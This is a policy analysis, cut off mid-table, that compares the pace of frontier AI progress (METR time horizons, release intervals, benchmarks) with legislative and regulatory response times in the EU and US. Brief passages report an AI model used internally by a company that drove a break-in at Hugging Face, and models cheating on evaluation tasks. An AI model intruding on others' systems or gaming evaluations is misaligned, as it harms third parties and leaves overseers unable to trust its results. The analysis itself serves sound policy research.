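The Commission sent its first formal requests within 24 days of gaining the power to do so, and a company began shutting down a dangerous test on the day it noticed the problem. These responses show that institutions can react to AI within weeks, but a single case is not enough to estimate how quickly they usually react or how likely the next response is to be as fast.

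The case is also subject to selection bias. Hugging Face noticed the attack and decided to disclose it, and the attacker turned out to be one of the world's best-known companies. A study like this can't include incidents that stay hidden, so a sample of public incidents will tend to understate detection times.

The speed of a response may also depend on how severe the harm is. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, and OpenAI said that its own customers' data was unaffected. Governments might move faster after an incident that killed people, but the worst cases could also leave much less time to respond, and the July dates don't show how much less.

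### Frontier models released in the same 146 days

AI developers continued to release new models while the institutions deliberated. The following releases fall clearly within the period:

- GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI. The company still described Astra as upcoming on 26 August, and AFP reported in October, in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), that an engineer had used it to decode a Napoleonic letter.
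- Gemini 4 Carbon, from Google, on 28 October, for selected users only.
- GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, from OpenAI, in November.
- Gemini 4 Neon, from Google, on 18 November.

This is a minimum. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis counts Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks and ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of it. If the Commission opens proceedings over the incident, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI will already have released GPT-6.2 Sol.

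## Measuring the pace of AI capability

Researchers can measure the pace of AI progress by how often developers release models, the length of tasks models can complete, how fast a composite benchmark score rises, or how long it takes models to largely solve a benchmark. The results differ enough that a law can appear slightly late by one measure and far too late by another.

### Release intervals

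A *release interval* is the time between successive frontier model releases, either from one developer or across all developers. It is easy to calculate because developers announce their releases. The table below covers February 2025 to early March 2026. It lists the main model in each release that METR measured, plus Gemini 2.5 Pro to give Google an earlier starting point.

| Developer | Releases | Intervals (days) | Median (days) |
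| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | o3 (16 April 2025), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December), GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026), GPT-5.4 (5 March) | 113, 104, 22, 56, 28 | 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November), Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 87, 75, 55, 56, 73 | 73 |
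| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) | 238, 93 | 166 |
| All three | 15 releases | 0 to 75 | About 20 |

A single company releases a new frontier model every two months or so, but a regulator responsible for all three would see one about every three weeks. Google's median is based on only two intervals between releases, so it is weak evidence of the company's usual pace.

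Releases continued at a similar or faster pace later in 2026. OpenAI released at least four more models by the end of November (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra), at most 68 days apart on average. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, at most about 16 days apart on average.

These figures depend on which models are included. Adding GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in February and November 2025, lowers the company's median from 56 days to 48.

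A bigger problem with counting releases is that they differ in size. If a company splits one large improvement into three small releases, AI appears to advance three times as fast. Release dates also leave out models that companies use only internally, such as the one that drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Release intervals are still the right measure for some purposes. For example, if a law requires a review of every new frontier model, the number of releases determines the reviewers' workload.

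### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *time horizon* is meant to measure how large each advance in AI capability is. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed this measure because it is hard to tell from benchmark scores what a model can do in practice.

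METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
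3. It runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so it can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the formula gives 1/2.

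A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often read it as the time the model can work alone. A model that succeeds is typically several times faster than the human. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and it always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

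The people METR timed were also new to each task. Someone who already knows a codebase might finish the same work much sooner, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

### How quickly the time horizon doubles

METR found in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. Reports of a further update in November gave another figure. The last column of the table below shows the growth factor for one year, 2^(365/D), where D is the doubling time in days.

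| Tasks and period | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original tasks, 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Expanded tasks, since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Expanded tasks, since 2024 | 89 days (none given) | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as reported | About 110 days (none given) | 10 times |

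METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed the tasks. The expanded set lowered the estimates for old models, by 57% for one version of GPT-4, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but acknowledges that they probably measure a slightly different trend. Starting in 2024 instead of 2023 has a larger effect, shortening the doubling time by about a third, though this estimate uses fewer models.

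The newest models are the hardest to measure because the expanded set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

METR had also not measured several important models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On 6 October, according to Metavert, METR's page still listed its last update as 8 May. That 151-day gap is longer than the 131-day doubling time, so the best-known measure of AI's pace was at least one doubling out of date.

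METR added much longer tasks to its tests on 20 November, when it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Some coverage of the update wrongly gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. It was seven, so a reader who relies on that coverage would miss most of the acceleration.

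### How far to trust the doubling time

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If METR overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. It would then have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, which could change the doubling time.

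A steady doubling time also doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible curve to convert the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trend since 2023 includes this easier range. Each doubling since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has probably required a larger improvement than the earlier doublings.

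The measured pace also depends on the required success rate. In Metavert's table, the 50% horizon rose from about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released 73 days later, while the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. These increases imply doubling times of about 57 days at the 50% success rate and 142 days at 80%, though two models are far too few to establish a trend. Rules about hacking and medical software might reasonably use different success rates, because an attacker can often try again after a failure, while a hospital needs software that rarely fails.

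The most serious criticism is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can mark, but much real work has neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

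Naam's ratios are uncertain because METR had not measured these models, so Naam inferred their horizons from a different benchmark index. Company staff may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, which would make the internal horizon too short. But other tests point in the same direction. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

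Given these results, a horizon of one working week is a poor guide to how much of an office's work AI could take over. The results are less reassuring about hacking, because attackers can usually check whether an attempt worked.

### Composite indices

A composite index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, which reduces the effect of any single flawed benchmark and makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the top score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its data as over the two years before, and dated the acceleration to April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024. The two measures use different methods and mostly different tasks, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that progress sped up in 2024.

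An index shows changes in pace well, but its points have no natural meaning. A model that scores 150 is not twice as capable as one that scores 75, so an index has no doubling time unless someone converts its points into another unit, as Naam did.

An index also depends on which benchmarks researchers have built. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

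### How long benchmarks last

The lifetime of a benchmark is the time from its publication until models have largely solved it. METR's expanded task set, released on 29 January 2026, had a short lifetime. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described it as "nearly saturated". The warning about measurements above 16 hours came 99 days after the release.

Models took longer to solve most of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Models reached 94% by September 2026, about 22 months later.

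A benchmark's lifetime depends heavily on how hard it was at the start. METR's tasks were already within reach of the best models when it published them, while FrontierMath's were not, so the 99 days and the 22 months don't show that AI improves faster at software than at mathematics. Lifetimes are more useful to a regulator who plans to write a specific test into a rule. If similar tests last between three months and two years, a test that takes three years to approve may be useless by the time companies have to pass it.

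The writer Benjamin Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a score of 32% by the end of 2026, was badly wrong. His *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) assessed 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

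Forecasts of the time horizon were also too low. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The seven-month trend implied a little under 20 hours. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that these forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The reported result for GPT-6 Astra matches the 80th percentile if a working week is 40 hours, although METR had added longer tasks by then.

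### Signs that the pace is changing

Projecting a doubling time from past data assumes that the causes of progress stay roughly the same, which is doubtful if AI systems do a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Staff had given the agents these tasks, each of which would take a person two to four hours. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

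An AI system that completes twice as many tasks does not necessarily double the speed of research, because people may still have to do the slowest parts. Fortune reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still chose the research priorities.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the whole frontier sped up by the same factor relative to the trend since 2023, the doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 66, or to between 44 and 101 days across METR's range.

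Outsiders cannot properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The 131-day trend may also include some of the same acceleration. The estimate is a good reason to include a faster case in any calculation, but it is a weak basis for the central case.

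### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on what the response is supposed to govern.

| What the response governs | Measure to use |
| --- | --- |
| Every new frontier model, for example through a review before release | Release interval, across all the companies covered |
| AI agents that carry out long software or hacking tasks | Time horizon on tasks of that kind |
| Models that must pass a named test | Lifetime of similar benchmarks |
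| AI systems that automate AI research | Success rates on real research tasks |
| General-purpose models as a whole | Composite index, to check whether the pace has changed |

Where a doubling time is suitable, an analyst should report a range, because the estimate depends on the period and the tasks measured. For software tasks, estimates so far run from 89 to 196 days, and the most recent reported figure is about 110. The gap between estimates grows when the analyst uses them to calculate how many doublings fit into a response that takes years. Nobody yet has a reliable doubling time for work that depends on judgement, and the software figure is not a safe substitute.

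## Timing legislatures

The EU's AI Act took 1,198 days to go from proposal to entry into force. The time horizon of the best models would double between 6 and 13 times in that period, given doubling times of 89 to 196 days. The Act took almost twice as long as the average EU law, and the EU later amended it in about a fifth of the time, so it is not a typical case, though people often cite it to show how slowly legislatures respond to AI.

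### The EU AI Act, step by step

The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act 14 months later. The table counts days from the proposal.

| Date | Step | Day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 588 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position | 594 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 784 |
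| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement | 962 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts the final text | 1,126 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 1,198 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin to apply | 1,383 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | 1,564 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 1,929 |
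| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2,416 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products | 2,660 |

Almost two-thirds of the time between the EU AI Act's proposal and its entry into force passed before Parliament and the Council were both ready to negotiate. Parliament's committees took until December 2021 to settle which of them would lead, and members then tabled more than 3,000 amendments. The negotiations between the two institutions took 178 days.

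The original proposal regulated AI by its use, for instance in hiring or policing, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Work on rules for these models began before ChatGPT. Member governments were already discussing the subject in late 2021, and the Council's position, which contained a first version, came only six days after ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT had more influence on Parliament, which added its own duties for the underlying models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for them that November, and the dispute put the final talks at risk. The institutions still reached a political agreement only about a year after the Council's first version, largely because the bill was already moving through both of them.

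The wait after enactment has grown. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to the late appointment of national authorities. For hiring software, 1,218 days will now pass between the Act's entry into force and the first high-risk duties, slightly longer than the Act took to become law. Some systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030, according to the law firm Cooley.

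Moving the AI Act's deadlines does not by itself make member states appoint the required authorities. The states had to do so by 2 August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that about a year later only a limited number had notified the Commission of their contact points.

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) simulates passing the Act earlier and phasing it in faster, using a measure of the burden on society while institutions lag behind the adoption of AI. Passing the Act a year earlier reduced this burden by 64%, while cutting the phase-in from two years to one reduced it by 30%. However, in the model the Act takes effect at the midpoint of the phase-in, so shortening the phase-in by a year brings the effect forward by only six months. This assumption accounts for most of the difference, so the simulation is weak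 evidence that early legislation matters more than quick enforcement.

### The Digital Omnibus as a second measurement

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Council adopted it 222 days later, on 29 June 2026. The AI Act took 1,126 days from proposal to Council adoption.

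| Stage | AI Act (days) | Omnibus (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal until both institutions have a position | 784 | 127 |
| Positions to political agreement | 178 | 42 |
| Political agreement to final adoption | 164 | 53 |
| Final adoption to entry into force | 72 | 28 |
| Total | 1,198 | 250 |

Every stage was shorter, but about 70% of the saving came before the negotiations began.

The most likely reason is that, without a new law by 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties would have started to apply before companies had the standards they needed to comply. The Council said the legislators gave this part of the package "utmost priority" because of that date, in a statement reposted as the European External Action Service's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Its drafters had shortened the usual 20-day wait after publication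 to three days.

The Omnibus was also a much smaller job than the Act, changing dates and particular duties in an existing law but not its basic approach. The Commission did not prepare a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature" (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Its consultations were brief and included a four-week call for evidence that opened 64 days before the proposal. Some of the speed therefore came from less preparation, which the 222-day figure does not include.

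Business groups mostly welcomed the law because it gave them more time and less paperwork. Consumer groups, civil society organizations and the EU's data protection authorities opposed parts of it. The legislators met some of these objections, for example by keeping a duty to register systems that a company has decided are not high-risk. They also set fixed dates for the high-risk duties to start, rejecting the Commission's plan to make the start depend on when standards were ready. Parliament's committees approved the final deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026).

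*The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (Sheil, 2026) describes a political roadmap, signed by the presidents of the three EU institutions, with target dates for priority laws. The roadmap probably contributed less, because they signed it on 24 April 2026, less than two weeks before the political agreement on the Omnibus.

Critics thought the process was too fast. In March 2026, Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* called it "a high-speed train" and reported doubts about whether members of Parliament could examine the text properly. The EU's Ombudswoman had already found procedural shortcomings in how the Commission prepared other fast-track proposals, on corporate sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling (European Ombudsman, *Urgent decision-making procedures need further monitoring, says Ombudswoman*). Those findings did not cover the AI Omnibus, but the Commission prepared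 it in a similar way.

The EU took 222 days to postpone a duty, which is easier than creating one because companies have nothing to prepare and no authority has to enforce anything new. A ban that legislators added to the Commission's proposal is better evidence of how quickly the EU can respond to a new AI danger. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban took effect at most 378 days after it was proposed, helped by wide support and a bill that already had to pass by August.

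### How long EU laws usually take

EU laws completed under the ordinary legislative procedure between 2019 and 2024 took an average of 17 months if they were agreed at first reading and 39 months if they needed a second reading (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). First-reading agreements made up 86% of the total (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Adoption of OLP acts*, 2025), so the overall average was roughly 20 months.

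Parliament and the Council agreed on both the AI Act and the Omnibus at first reading. The AI Act took 37 months, more than twice the average for laws agreed at that stage, and the Omnibus took a little over 7 months, less than half the average.

The average covers only completed laws, so it leaves out proposals that have stalled. Many proposals can be pending at once. According to Sheil's figures, the Commission had tabled 156 competitiveness initiatives by the end of August 2026, and only 47 of them had been adopted. The average also mixes landmark laws with routine updates and emergency measures on Covid-19 and Ukraine.

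Seventeen months is probably optimistic for a new, disputed AI law. An analyst could use it as the fast case and the AI Act's 37 months as the slow one. The Omnibus is a better guide for an amendment that most governments want and that has a deadline.

### The US Congress

The most direct figures on how long Congress takes to pass AI provisions are a side remark in a study of something else. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents from the AGORA database to see which risks and industries they covered. The documents include proposals as well as enacted laws, and their last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Hung and colleagues mention that several of the enacted documents took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, and give three examples:

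| Provision | Days |
| --- | --- |
| Research fellowships on flood forecasting, which may use AI | 664 |
| AI training for government staff who buy goods and services | 445 |
| Changes to government systems for countering human trafficking | 435 |

The study gives no median or distribution, so these figures show that long gaps occur but not how common they are. All three provisions also concern only what the government itself does. Rules on how AI companies build or test models would probably attract more opposition.

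The 664 days can also understate the real delay, because every unfinished bill dies at the end of a two-year Congress and its supporters have to introduce it again. The gap between introduction and enactment can therefore hardly exceed two years for any federal law, however long people have been trying to pass it. To measure the real delay, an analyst would have to link each law to earlier versions of the same idea and treat ideas that have not yet passed as right-censored.

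How long Congress took to pass the Take It Down Act depends on which version of the bill is counted. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Congress Docket's *S. 146* (2025), the bill was introduced on 16 January 2025 and passed the Senate 28 days later. The House passed it on 28 April and the president signed it on 19 May, 123 days after its introduction. But Senator Ted Cruz had first proposed it in June 2024, as Hogan Lovells' *Take It Down Act* notes. The Senate passed that version too, but it lapsed because the House did not vote on it in time. Counting from the first version, Congress took about 11 months.

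The measured response time also depends on the end date chosen. The criminal ban took effect when the president signed the law, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The ban took effect 123 days after the 2025 bill was introduced, and the platform deadline fell 488 days after.

Congress passes many of its AI provisions as parts of larger bills. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found that a large share of the AI provisions enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 came from the annual defence bill. Because the bill passes every year, supporters of a provision left out one year can try again the next. In December 2025, the bill included limited safeguards on how intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December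 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The defence bill suits rules for the military and intelligence agencies better than rules for private AI companies, because opponents can ask why rules for companies belong in it.

### US states

State legislatures have passed AI laws much more often than Congress. By 1 July 2026, more than half of the states had together enacted over 100 AI laws in their current terms (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Four prominent bills show how differently the time can be divided.

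| Bill | Introduced | Legislature passes it | Governor acts | Duties apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | August 2024 | Veto, September 2024 | Never |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Signature, September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | Signature, December 2025 | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | April 2024 | May 2024 | Signature, May 2024 | Originally 1 February 2026; postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026 |

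California's SB 1047 went from introduction to veto in 235 days, a month less than SB 53 later took to go from introduction to signing. Similar times are to be expected, because the legislature's calendar sets deadlines for each house to pass bills and for the governor to act on them. A California bill that succeeds at the first attempt will usually take most of a year. The veto made the response much longer, and SB 53's duties began to apply 694 days after SB 1047 was introduced.

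New York's RAISE Act requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in about three months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The final version gives companies until January 2027 to comply, which is a longer wait than either of the earlier stages.

Colorado was the fastest of the four, taking 37 days from the bill's introduction to its signature. The law aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as those about jobs or loans. The legislature received the bill on 10 April 2024 and passed it four weeks later, at the end of its session. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. Colorado acted this quickly partly by leaving disagreements about the law to be settled later. Polis had serious reservations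 and urged legislators to revise the law before it took effect. They could not agree on a revision, so a special session in August 2025 postponed the duties to 30 June 2026, which gave them another regular session to rewrite it. On that timetable, companies would have had 774 days between the signature and the first duties.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) studies North Carolina, where an executive order set up a council on AI while a bill with enforcement provisions, Senate Bill 735, stayed in committee. The governor can create AI inventories and oversight teams without the legislature, but only legislators can give the state new powers to penalize companies or let individuals sue. They have not voted the bill down, so a study of response times should count it as unfinished.

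Congress could also undo state AI laws. It rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation (*Regulating AI*, 2026), but a more recent draft bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the bill passed, laws like SB 53 could lose much of their force soon after they took effect.

### What made crisis laws fast

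Congress can act much faster than in any of these examples. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The 2008 bank rescue gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to stabilize the financial system. It became law on 3 October, about two weeks after the Treasury sent Congress a draft and 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

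A database that subtracts the date of introduction from the date of enactment would make the PATRIOT Act look many times faster than the bank rescue, although it was the slower response. The final version of the PATRIOT Act was introduced under a new bill number only three days before President George W. Bush signed it. The Senate attached the bank rescue to an unrelated bill on mental health insurance from March 2007, so the rescue would appear to have taken almost 19 months.

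Three conditions might explain why Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008 so quickly: a visible shock, a text that officials had already drafted, and a sponsor in the executive branch. Both laws had all three. The Justice Department had wanted some of the surveillance powers for years and sent Congress a draft eight days after the September 11 attacks. In April 2008, Treasury officials had written a contingency plan for a banking crisis. The table shows which of the three conditions were present in other cases.

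| Case | Time | Shock | Text at hand | Executive sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PATRIOT Act | 45 days from the attacks | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Bank rescue | 18 days from Lehman's bankruptcy | Yes | In outline | Yes |
| Colorado's AI law | 37 days from introduction | No | Yes, from a similar Connecticut bill | No |
| Take It Down Act | 123 days from reintroduction | Individual cases | Yes, the 2024 bill | Yes, including the First Lady |
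| Digital Omnibus | 222 days from proposal | No | Yes | Yes, the Commission |
| US background checks for gun buyers, 2013 | Failed after four months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Colorado passed a law quickly without a shock or an executive sponsor, so a legislature can act fast without either. The gun bill is evidence that a legislature can sometimes fail to act even with all three. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, President Barack Obama backed wider background checks, and two senators wrote a compromise text. The compromise received 54 votes in the Senate in April 2013, six fewer than it needed. Americans were already divided about guns, and the shooting did not change enough senators' minds.

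Of the three conditions, a drafted text has the best support from these cases, since every fast law had at least part of one. The evidence is still weak, because many drafted bills never pass. A deadline also seems to help, as it did with the Omnibus and at the end of Colorado's session, but legislatures can still miss it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a major US surveillance power, lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress repeatedly deadlocked over renewing it, Tech Policy Press reports.

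Even a severe shock may not be enough to pass a law at the first vote. The House rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, and share prices fell steeply the same day. It approved a revised version four days later. Members could see the consequences of voting no, but they may not be able to when experts warn them about an AI system that has not yet caused serious harm. A shock can also delay other laws. When the closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised fuel prices in 2026, the Commission postponed its proposal to end imports of Russian oil, as Sheil describes.

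Congress passed no statute in the 146 days after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It had a drafted proposal but no bill sponsored by the White House. This fits the idea that an executive sponsor matters in Congress, but an election was also approaching, and the break-in was a much milder shock than an attack that kills thousands of people.

Crisis laws also take effect quickly because they mostly give new powers or money to officials who are already in place. The FBI could start using its new surveillance powers almost at once, and the Treasury put money into the first banks 25 days after the rescue became law. An AI law could take effect as quickly if it gave an existing authority a power it was ready to use, such as ordering a company to stop a test. A law that required companies to build new safety processes, or a government to hire specialist inspectors, would take longer to have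 an effect, even if Congress passed it in two weeks.

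## Timing US agency rules

A statute often leaves the details to an agency, and companies may have nothing specific to comply with until the agency writes its rules. Published figures for how long an important US rule takes range from 13 months to nearly eight years, so an analyst who picks the wrong one could misjudge the timing of an AI rule by several years.

### The steps of notice and comment

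Most important federal rules go through notice and comment. The table gives the usual order, though agencies can repeat or skip some steps.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiation | Managers decide that a rule may be needed and approve a plan | No limit |
| Analysis | Staff collect data, estimate costs and benefits, and draft the text | No limit |
| First White House review | Officials check the draft of a significant rule | Up to 90 days, plus one extension of up to 30 |
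| Proposal and comments | The agency publishes the draft and the public responds | Usually 30 to 60 days, sometimes 180 |
| Final drafting | The agency answers the comments and revises the text | No limit |
| Second White House review | Officials check the final text | As for the first review |
| Effective date | The published rule takes effect | At least 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major rule |
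| Court challenge | People or companies harmed by the rule can sue | Varies |

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), carries out both reviews. A rule counts as significant if, for example, it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or raises new legal or policy issues. The review limits come from JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*, and the comment periods come from *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of AI licensing by Mark and Scher (2025). The waiting periods before a rule takes effect come from *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. In the same report, GAO found that agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without first proposing them.

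GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that about a quarter of the major rules agencies issued between January 2021 and January 2025 had effective dates inconsistent with the 60-day minimum wait.

Steps with a time limit account for little of the time an agency takes to make a rule. White House review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, so two reviews and a 60-day comment period take about seven months. The 16 rules that GAO timed in an earlier *Federal Rulemaking* report (2009) took just over four years on average, about seven times as long.

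Agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards, must show that employers in every affected industry can meet a new standard and afford it. Its staff visit worksites to check this, but generally only with the employer's permission. If they need an industry survey, designing it and getting OMB's approval takes at least a year. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that OSHA's standards took 93 months on average, including 54 before the proposal.

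### What the duration studies found

There are four main studies of how long rules take. Two are the GAO reports, and the other two use the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules in preparation. One of these is *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants agencies to act faster. The other is from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which argues that agencies face too few barriers.

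| Study | Rules | Clock starts | Time to final rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
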